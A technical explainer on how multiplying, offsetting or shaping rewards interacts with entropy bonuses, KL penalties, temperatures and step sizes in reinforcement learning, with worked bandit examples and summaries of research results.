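# How the size of rewards affects reinforcement learning: entropy bonuses, KL penalties and step sizes

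## The basic terms of reinforcement learning and one running example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards that follow its actions. Whoever sets up the task chooses the unit of reward, so a win at chess can count as 1 point or as 100. Multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive number doesn't change the best way to behave, but it may change the course of learning. It can also change the behavior the program ends up with if the program's objective includes terms besides reward, as many do in practice.

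### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey (Murphy, 2024), describes an agent (the learning program) that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment responds with a reward $r$ and a new state. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

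The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the returns a learner must estimate can be a hundred times larger than the rewards it receives. Some tasks go on forever, while episodic tasks end in a terminal state, after which a new episode starts.

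The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

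Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$, the reward multiplier, multiplies each term of the return by $c$. The return and every value, Q-value and advantage are therefore multiplied by $c$ too. A policy that had a higher expected return than another still does, so the optimal policies do not depend on $c$.

### Entropy, KL divergence and gradient steps

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In a single state,

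$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a).$$

A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. A fair coin flip between two actions has entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the maximum for two actions, and a 90/10 split has 0.325. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. (Base-2 logarithms give bits instead, and one bit is 0.693 nats.)

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy is from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, also in nats:

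$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies is 0 when they are identical. The KL divergence of a 90/10 policy from a 50/50 reference is 0.368 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions.

Neither formula contains a reward, so multiplying every reward by a thousand leaves the entropy of a fair coin flip at 0.693 nats. An objective that adds entropy to the return, or subtracts KL divergence from it, therefore needs a coefficient to convert nats into units of reward. This coefficient is the temperature $\alpha$ for entropy and the KL coefficient $\beta$ for KL divergence.

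The other piece of machinery is the gradient step. Most modern learners store their policy, or their estimates of value, in adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ of an objective $J$ is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter: how fast $J$ rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves every parameter in proportion to its slope,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta),$$

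where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose $J$ is the expected return, one slope is 0.25 and $\eta$ is 0.1. The parameter moves by 0.025. With every reward a hundred times larger the slope is 25 and the parameter moves by 2.5. The direction is the same, but a slope describes $J$ only close to where the learner stands, and a single step that long can land somewhere quite different from where a hundred short steps, each with a fresh gradient, would have led.

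### One choice between c and nothing

The smallest useful example has one state, one step and two actions. One-state problems are called "bandits". Action A gives a reward of $c$ and action B gives 0, so their Q-values are $c$ and 0. If a policy picks A with probability $p$, its value is $pc$, the advantage of A is $(1-p)c$, and the advantage of B is $-pc$. If $p = 1/2$ and $c = 10$, the two advantages are $+5$ and $-5$.

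An ideal maximizer knows both payoffs and aims only to maximize expected return, so it always picks A when $c$ is positive, whether A's advantage is a thousandth of a point or a million points.

Later sections add four things to this chooser in turn: an entropy bonus, a reference policy with a penalty for leaving it, a learning rate, and a value estimate that starts at some number and must move to the correct one. Each brings a quantity that does not grow with the rewards, so $c$ then matters.

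### Three levels of "no difference"

The claim that a change of reward makes no difference can mean three things:

1. The set of optimal policies stays the same.
2. The soft-optimal policy stays the same. This is the policy that maximizes expected return plus an entropy bonus, or expected return minus a KL penalty.
3. The whole sequence of policies that a learner passes through stays the same, from the first update to the last.

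Multiplying rewards by $c$ always preserves the set of optimal policies, and so do many less obvious changes to the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that the changes that preserve this set are exactly those that keep the same actions optimal in every state. They also proved that far fewer changes preserve the soft-optimal policy at a fixed temperature, and rescaling is not one of them.

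The running example shows why. With $\alpha = 1$, a policy that always picks A scores $c$, since it has no entropy, and a policy that flips a fair coin scores $c/2 + 0.693$. The coin flip scores higher at $c = 0.1$ (0.743 against 0.1) but lower at $c = 10$ (5.693 against 10). The soft-optimal policy lies between these two, near the coin flip when $c$ is small and near always picking A when $c$ is large.

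If $\alpha$ also grows by the factor $c$, the entire objective grows by that factor, so the same policy maximizes it again. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models from rewards, derives the same result for the KL penalty. Multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same constant leaves the optimum of the penalized objective unchanged, though the paper notes that scale may still affect how fast the policy converges.

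In practice, it can matter a good deal whether one scales down the reward signal or the learning rate. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), a paper on models that control robots, multiplies the return by 0.05 in the training loss. This number comes from a rough estimate. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that gets at most two steps closer to its goal per time step, returns reach about $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, so a factor of 0.05 brings them into the range from $-1$ to 1. In simulation, a small factor of this kind did much to keep training stable. A lower learning rate does not have the same effect, because it also weakens regularizers such as weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero. A smaller multiplier weakens only the reward signal.

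Any change to the rewards that preserves the soft-optimal policy at a fixed temperature also preserves the optimal policies. Preserving the sequence of policies is not always a stricter requirement, because the sequence depends on the learner, and some learners produce the same sequence whatever the value of $c$. For example, a program might keep a table with one estimate per action, all starting at zero. After each reward, it moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward. It picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random choice. If the rewards are multiplied by $c$ and the random draws stay the same, every estimate is also multiplied by $c$, so the ranking of the actions and the program's choices stay the same. This program is a scale-invariant learner, although the same rescaling would change the soft-optimal policy of its task.

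Potential-based shaping adds rewards whose discounted sum, from a given starting state, is the same for every policy. It preserves the optimal policies and the soft-optimal one, but it can change what a learner does during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result that, for a learner with a table of Q-values, shaping has the same effect on the updates as starting from different Q-values. A learner with shaping and one with different starting values behave identically only if their rule for picking actions is unaffected by adding the same constant to all the Q-values in a state. The paper warns against assuming this equivalence for neural networks.

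### Size, sign and offset

"Larger rewards" can mean larger gaps between good and bad outcomes, positive numbers in place of negative ones, or a constant added to everything. These are different changes, and only the first comes from a reward multiplier. The running example, starting from $c = 1$, keeps them apart:

| Change to the rewards | A pays | B pays | Gap (A minus B) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
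| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Multiply by 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | A |
| Subtract 1 from both | 0 | −1 | 1 | A |
| Multiply by −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | B |

Multiplying the rewards by a positive number scales the gap between them and keeps their signs. Adding an offset doesn't change the gap, but it can make every reward negative. An ideal maximizer with one choice to make has the same incentive to choose A whether A earns a prize of 1 or B earns a penalty of 1. The multiplier $c$ is always positive because a negative one would make the worse action the better one.

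Over many steps, an offset can change which policy is best, which a positive multiplier cannot do. In a task that never ends, adding $b$ to every reward adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episodic task, the total added depends on how long the episode lasts. Suppose an agent can stop at once for a reward of 1, or walk for three steps and collect 0, 0 and 2. Without discounting, walking is better, with a return of 2 rather than 1, and it stays better under every positive multiplier. If we subtract 1 from each reward, stopping returns 0 and walking returns $-1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, so stopping becomes the best policy.

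De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, describe the general pattern: a large enough subtraction makes it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, and a large enough addition makes it optimal to drag it out. Their remedy treats the terminal state as an endless loop in which the offset continues to apply. If the learner subtracts $b$ from each reward, it also charges $b/(1-\gamma)$ for everything after the end, and the original ranking of policies comes back. (With $\gamma = 1$ that charge is infinite, so they derive another form for undiscounted episodes.)

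Adding a constant to every reward can affect learning even when it cannot change which policy is best. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to protect simulated computer networks in episodes of exactly 100 steps, so a constant changed every policy's total reward by the same amount. One reward function subtracted a point for each compromised computer in a network of ten. Adding 10 turned this into a point for each safe computer, which made the rewards positive instead of negative but kept the differences between them the same. In one of their set-ups, agents trained with the negative version had an average of 1.57 computers compromised, compared with 1.49 for the positive version. Changing what was rewarded made a much bigger difference than changing the sign. With a simpler reward of 1 point when no computer was compromised and 0 otherwise,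 the average fell to 0.90.

Bates and colleagues then shifted that simpler reward by several constants, and at first the shifts had a significant effect because of how the software limited updates. Their agents used PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of value, and the standard implementation put one shared limit on the size of both updates. An offset moves the true values far from where the estimate starts. The resulting errors in the value estimate used up the shared limit, so the policy hardly learned. The researchers then gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks and separate limits, and tuned some other settings. After these changes, all 25 training runs in the easiest set-up found the best policy at every shift. In the hardest set-up, subtracting 1.5 from the reward still left an average of 4.98 computers compromised, compared with 2.69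 with no shift.

Offsets had a stronger effect in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where a neural network learned Q-values to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. Every negative shift beat every positive one, and with positive shifts the learner failed completely on problems larger than size 50. The effect was probably stronger because this learner picks its actions directly from its value estimates, whereas PPO uses them only to help train a separate policy. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to changing the starting point of the value estimates. If estimates start near zero and all rewards are negative, each action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent explores the untried ones. If rewards are positive,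 the agent tends to stick with whatever it tried first.

Multiplying the rewards by a large $c$ also moves true values away from a starting estimate of zero, but it widens the gaps between actions by the same factor. With $c = 100$, A is worth 100 and the gap to B is 100. If we instead add 100 to both of the original payoffs, A is worth 101 but the gap is still 1. The learner then has to detect a difference of 1 between two estimates that must both rise from 0 to about 100.

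## Which changes to the reward leave which policies unchanged

A positive multiplier preserves the whole ranking of policies, and the proof takes one line. Take a policy $\pi$ and list every possible transition: a state, an action and the state that follows. Next to each transition, write how often $\pi$ is expected to make it, with later occurrences discounted by $\gamma$ per step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this list of numbers the occupancy measure, $\eta^\pi$. If $R$ lists the rewards in the same order, the expected return of $\pi$ is the sum of the products, $J(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$, and so

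$$\eta^\pi \cdot (cR) = c\,(\eta^\pi \cdot R).$$

The occupancy measure doesn't depend on the rewards, so every policy's expected return changes by the same positive factor.

### Potential-based shaping

Some additions to the reward also preserve the ranking of policies, but the obvious ones often don't. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it moved toward the goal.

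Klassen reduces the problem to four states in a row with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever gains 1 per round trip and collects more than 100 in total.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, fixed this by taking the bonus back whenever the agent retreats. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

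$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row add 3 to the reward for each forward move and subtract 3 from the reward for each backward move. These changes cancel over a trip forward and back, so its total reward is still −2.

The reason this works in general is that the added terms cancel along any path. Over three steps, with discounting, they come to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

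Each potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so the total after $N$ steps is $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The value of each state $s$ and all its Q-values fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages don't change.

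Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. Such a change is therefore safe only if the designer knows something more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping is still the only safe addition even when the addition has to be safe only in a much smaller set of environments.

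Episodes that end need extra care, because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish and the agent may be able to choose where to end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent is next to both, in a state of potential 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent goes to the state with reward 0. This happens at any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

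Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. If the potentials rose along the way, the last step cancels all the bonuses the agent has collected. When a time limit cuts an episode off in an ordinary state, the potential of that state must also be zero for that episode, though it can keep its usual value in episodes that pass through it.

### Adding a constant

Shaping gives a compact explanation of what a constant offset does. If every state has the same potential $\Phi$, each step adds $\gamma\Phi - \Phi = -(1-\gamma)\Phi$. To add a constant $k$ to every reward, choose

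$$\Phi = -\frac{k}{1-\gamma}.$$

In a task that never ends, adding $k$ is a special case of shaping, so it does not change the ranking of policies.

In an episodic task, the equivalence fails at the last step. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = -1$, so that $\Phi = 10$. Proper shaping sets the potential to zero at the end, so it subtracts 1 from every reward except the last and 10 from the last. This lowers the discounted return of a one-step episode by 10 and that of a three-step episode by $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 \times 10 = 10$. Subtracting 1 from every reward, including the last, lowers the one-step return by 1 and the three-step return by 2.71, which favors short episodes.

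The 2022 paper on optimistic curiosity exploration treats offsets as a change of starting values but leaves out this condition on terminal states, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The condition matters most in tasks that give the same reward on every step until the episode ends, such as balancing a pole on a cart for 1 point per step. Subtracting 2 from each reward makes every step worth −1, so the best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible.

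### Transformations that bend the scale

An increasing transformation of the rewards can change which action is best, even though it keeps the rewards in the same order. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble is better because its expected reward is 5. If we replace each reward with its square root, the certain option gives 2 and the gamble gives 0 or 3.16, an average of 1.58, so the certain option is now better.

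If every reward is $c$ times larger before the square root is taken, both averages are multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$, so the sure option still has the higher average. The reversal can also happen without chance. Without discounting, a route with rewards of 9 and then 0 has a higher total than a route with rewards of 4 and then 4. After square roots the totals are 3 and 4, because the square root applies to each reward separately rather than to the return. Some learners clip or compress their rewards in ways that have the same kind of effect.

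There is a parallel in utility theory, where preferences between gambles determine a person's utilities up to a positive factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues translated this into reinforcement learning. Multiplying all returns by a positive factor corresponds to multiplying the rewards, and adding a constant to all returns corresponds to shaping with the same potential in every starting state. Someone who only ranks sure outcomes reveals much less: a ranking of 10 above 4 above 0 can't settle whether to gamble. (Noisy comparisons do carry information about size, which matters when language models learn from human preferences.)

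### How much of the reward a policy reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. If two reward functions lead to the same policy, an observer can't tell them apart by watching that policy. So the changes to the reward that leave a policy unchanged are the ones the observer can't detect. Skalse and colleagues derived lists of these changes for environments with finitely many states and actions, assuming that the observer knows $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities.

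Their results also cover redistribution over next states, which is possible when rewards depend on which state comes next. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the reward could be 10 for one and 0 for the other, or 5 for both. Redistribution is the only change that leaves all Q-values the same.

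| Change to the rewards | Q-values | Soft-optimal policy at a fixed temperature | Ranking of all policies | Set of optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution over next states | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential-based shaping | Can change | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive multiplier | Can change | Can change | Same | Same |
| Any optimality-preserving transformation | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |

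An optimality-preserving transformation is the least restrictive of these. It assigns any number $\Psi(s)$ to each state $s$ and allows any new rewards that meet two conditions. For each action that was optimal before, the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $\Psi$ of the next state must equal $\Psi(s)$. For every other action, this total must fall short of $\Psi(s)$, by any amount. $\Psi(s)$ is then the new optimal value of each state, and the same actions remain optimal. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant $c$ is the case where $\Psi$ is $c$ times the old optimal value and every shortfall is $c$ times the old one.

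In the choice between A, which pays $c$, and B, which pays 0, such a transformation can change the payoffs to any two numbers as long as A's is larger. For example, they could become 4 and 3.9, or $-2$ and $-500$. An observer who sees an optimal agent always pick A can infer that A pays more than B, but not how much more. Even that inference assumes that the agent would sometimes pick each action if the two were tied. If it always picks the same action in a tie, the observer can't tell whether A pays more than B or the same.

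With more than two actions, knowing the optimal policies also leaves much of the ranking undetermined. Suppose three actions give rewards of 10, 9 and 0. Always taking the middle action gives 9, while a coin flip between the other two averages 5. If the middle reward drops to 1, the best action is the same, but the coin flip is now better than the middle action. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and a positive multiplier. They also proved that knowing the optimal actions is always enough to recover the ranking only if there is one state with two actions, as in the choice between A and B. The rest of the ranking matters in practice because many learners stop well short of an optimal policy.

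The numerical distance between two reward functions does not reliably show whether they rank policies the same way. It can be huge between $R$ and $1000R$, which rank all policies identically, and arbitrarily small between a tiny reward function and its negative, which rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore define the STARC metrics, a family of distances that first remove differences due to shaping and redistribution and then divide each reward function by its own size. Under these metrics, two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way, so multiplying either one by a positive constant does not change the distance.

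### When the size becomes readable

An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about its rewards than an optimal one does. Two models of such agents are common in inverse reinforcement learning. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks actions with probabilities

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{A_*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{A_*(s,a')/\alpha}},$$

where $A_*$ is the advantage under an optimal policy and $\alpha$ is the temperature. This way of turning values into probabilities is the softmax function. A maximum-causal-entropy agent follows the soft-optimal policy for expected return plus an entropy bonus. It also uses a softmax, but over Q-values that include the future entropy bonuses.

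In a one-step choice the two models agree. Over several steps they can differ, because the Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as if it would act perfectly from then on. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveler who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. The faster route is better for someone who never misses a connection, but someone who makes mistakes may sensibly prefer the direct train. Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy bonus roughly captures this kind of caution.

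For both models at a known temperature, Skalse and colleagues proved that the policy determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. The positive multiplier is no longer on the list. A softmax gives the same probabilities for two sets of values only if they differ by the same constant for every action. Shaping has just this effect, since it lowers every Q-value in a state by $\Phi(s)$. A multiplier stretches the gaps between the values. In the choice between A and B, the probability of A is

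$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c/\alpha}},$$

which at $\alpha = 1$ is 0.73 for $c = 1$ and 0.88 for $c = 2$. An observer can solve this for the reward:

$$c = \alpha \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An agent that picks A 90% of the time has $c = 2.2$ if its temperature $\alpha$ is 1 and $c = 22$ if its temperature is 10. Its behavior determines only the ratio $c/\alpha$. The same holds over many steps, because multiplying all the rewards and the temperature by the same number leaves either kind of policy unchanged. An observer can therefore work out the size of the rewards only if they know the temperature from another source.

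If the true temperature is 1 and the observer assumes 10, the inferred rewards are ten times too large but still rank all policies correctly. The error matters when someone adds the inferred reward to another reward, such as a cost in dollars, or uses it to train a new agent with an entropy bonus at temperature 1, which would behave much less randomly than the original agent. Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are worse. Skalse and Abate found that even mild ones can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

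The formula for $c$ also needs the exact probability of each action, which is hard to estimate when the gap is large. The agent picks B about once in 22,000 choices at a gap of ten temperatures, and about once in 485 million at a gap of twenty. An observer who saw a thousand choices would almost certainly see only A in both cases, and could put a lower bound on the gap but not an upper one. Real people's mistakes also don't follow a softmax exactly, and a different model of those mistakes would give different reward sizes for the same frequencies.

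Even a correct inference about rewards may not hold in a new environment. In the earlier example, an observer can't distinguish an action that gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chances from one that gives 5 either way. If the chance of the better outcome rises to 90%, the first action's expected reward becomes 9, while the second's stays at 5. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, the expected reward that the observer infers for the new one can be any number.

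### The path of learning

All of these theorems concern finished policies, whether optimal or soft-optimal, and don't cover how a learner gets there or how long it takes. Müller and Kudenko trained agents with tables of Q-values to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each state as the potential. This is about as helpful as shaping can be, because every optimal move gets a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other move gets less. Even so, agents whose Q-values all started at 1 or at $-1$ had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

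High initial values make the agent try every action and low ones make it stick with an early action, much as negative and positive reward offsets do, respectively. Initial values of 0 led to fast convergence, but the agent's performance took much longer to settle. Slightly pessimistic initial values, 0.01 from zero, gave the best results because they let the agent distinguish an optimal move as soon as it finds one.

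The strong interaction between shaping and starting values fits Wiewiora's proof, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that shaping is equivalent to a change in the starting values. The effect of a given starting value also depends on the reward multiplier. If Müller and Kudenko had multiplied the rewards and the potentials by 100, a start at $-1$ would have led to the same choices as a start at $-0.01$ with the original rewards.

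## Entropy bonuses and the temperature

Starting values affect how a learner reaches its final policy. An entropy bonus also changes the final policy itself, because the learner gives up some reward for more randomness. How much it gives up depends on the size of the rewards.

Researchers use the entropy bonus mainly to keep a learner exploring, because a learner that settles on one action early stops finding out about the others. The bonus also spreads the policy's choices over actions that are about equally good, which can help if conditions change after training.

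### Why the best policy is a softmax

In a single state, a policy's score is its expected reward plus $\alpha$ times its entropy:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[Q(a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a)\big].$$

To find the policy with the highest score, define the softmax policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a e^{Q(a)/\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a) + \alpha \ln Z$. If we put this in place of $Q(a)$, the score becomes

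$$\alpha \ln Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies are identical. The softmax is therefore the unique best policy, and its score is $\alpha \ln Z$.

In the choice between A, which pays $c$, and B, which pays 0, a temperature of $\alpha = 1$ gives these results:

| $c$ | Probability of A | Expected reward | Entropy | Score |
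|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.052 | 0.692 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 9.9995 | 0.0005 | 10.00005 |

At $c = 0.1$ almost the whole score comes from entropy, and at $c = 10$ almost the whole score comes from reward.

The reward lost to randomness is $c$ times the probability of B, which comes to 0.048, 0.269 and 0.0005 in the three rows. The loss is largest in the middle row because a small gap makes mistakes frequent but minor, while a large gap makes them serious but very rare. The temperature $\alpha$ limits the softmax policy's loss in a single choice to about $0.28\alpha$ with two actions, and to at most $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the number of actions in general.

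### The exchange between c and α

In a longer task the agent collects a bonus in every state it visits, so the value of an action has to include the entropy that comes later. The values then satisfy the soft Bellman equation, where $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The formula for $V$ is the same as the formula for the best score in the one-state case. In the ordinary Bellman equation, $V(s)$ is the largest Q-value in the state, and the soft version approaches that maximum as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The soft-optimal policy is again a softmax, $\pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha}$.

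If every reward is $c$ times larger, the objective for any policy becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c\,r_t + \alpha H_t\big) = c\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r_t + \frac{\alpha}{c} H_t\Big),$$

where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy in the state at step $t$. The factor $c$ in front doesn't affect which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by $c$ therefore has exactly the same effect on the soft-optimal policy as dividing the temperature by $c$, in any task and for any $\gamma$. Rewards ten times larger at $\alpha = 1$ give the same policy as the original rewards at $\alpha = 0.1$. (The same exchange holds for the KL coefficient, since an entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty toward a reference policy that ignores the state, as *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.)

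### The reward scale in the first version of SAC

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which became the best-known learner with an entropy bonus. SAC trains two kinds of neural network, a critic and an actor, on stored experience. The critic estimates soft Q-values. The actor is the policy, and each update moves it closer to the softmax of the critic's estimates. The actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, where each force is one action dimension.

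The paper leaves $\alpha$ out of most of its formulas, because dividing the rewards by $\alpha$ has the same effect. The researchers therefore controlled the randomness of the policy through a reward multiplier, and they reported that it was the only setting they had to tune for each task:

| Simulated robot | Action dimensions | Tuned multiplier | Equivalent temperature for the original rewards |
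|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v1 | 3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Walker2d-v1 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-v1 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Ant-v1 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid-v1 | 17 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Humanoid (rllab) | 21 | 10 | 0.1 |

On Ant-v1, a four-legged robot, the policy stayed nearly uniform and made little use of the reward signal when the reward multiplier was too small. When the multiplier was too large, the robot learned quickly at first, but the policy became almost deterministic, stopped exploring and got stuck in a poor local optimum.

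Both failures are consistent with the exchange between $c$ and $\alpha$, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. A larger multiplier also makes the critic's targets larger, and the critic's learning rate stayed at 0.0003 throughout. Training with $c = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$ has the same optimal policy as training with $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, but one run may come closer to that policy than the other.

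### More actions and longer tasks

The right multiplier also depends on how much entropy the policy can have. With $n$ discrete actions, entropy ranges from 0 to $\ln n$, so a state with 100 actions offers a bonus of up to $4.6\alpha$ and a state with two actions only $0.69\alpha$. For continuous actions, each dimension adds entropy. If the rewards don't grow with the number of dimensions, a robot with more joints needs a larger multiplier or a lower temperature. SAC's tuned values fit this only roughly. Both humanoids needed larger multipliers than the smaller robots, but the humanoid with 21 action dimensions needed a smaller one than the humanoid with 17. The tasks' different reward formulas also affect the tuned values.

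Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, show how the number of actions distorts a policy. In one example, a junction has a direct route to the exit and a route through a hub. The hub offers $n$ actions, all of which lead to the exit, and every route has the same total reward. The choice of actions at the hub adds $\alpha \ln n$ to its soft value, so the agent takes the direct route with probability $1/(n+1)$, or 10% when the hub has nine actions. Because all the routes tie, neither $c$ nor $\alpha$ affects this probability. If the direct route's reward is $c$ higher, the odds in its favor become $e^{c/\alpha}$ to $n$, so the agent takes it more than half the time only when $c$ exceeds $\alpha \ln n$.

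Loops are more dangerous. In another example, a state has one action that leaves and $n$ that lead back to the same state. Let every action cost 1, with no discounting. The probability of leaving is

$$1 - n\,e^{-1/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the agent's chance of leaving on each step is 75% with three loops and 1.5% with twelve, so with twelve it takes about 67 steps on average to leave. With thirteen loops, the formula gives a negative probability. The agent can then gain more from entropy than it loses in step penalties, and the soft value is infinite. Doubling the penalty per step raises the largest number of loops with a finite soft value from 12 to 148.

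The same thing happened in an experiment on a grid with an adjustable number of dimensions. The agent had to go from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of $-1$ per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a temperature of 0.4. It could move forward or backward along each dimension, which makes $2d$ actions in $d$ dimensions. Above six dimensions, the expected time to reach the goal became very large. Moving at random earns an entropy bonus of $0.4 \ln(2d)$ per step, which is 0.994 in six dimensions and 1.056 in seven, so from seven dimensions on, the bonus for wandering is larger than the penalty for each step.

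Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there. The largest possible bonus is then $\alpha$ in every state. In the junction example the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/3 however many actions the hub has, and on the grid it stayed fairly close to the shortest path. A single multiplier for the whole task can have the same effect only if all states have the same number of actions. In a drug-design task, an agent builds molecules from fragments, and the number of available fragments depends on the molecule so far. An ordinary soft learner favored states with many options. The corrected learner had a higher median reward throughout training and found many distinct molecules with high rewards.

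When an action has lasting effects, the gap between its value and that of an alternative grows with the discount factor $\gamma$. If one action leads to 1 point per step forever and the other to nothing, the gap is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For that choice, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying the rewards by ten.

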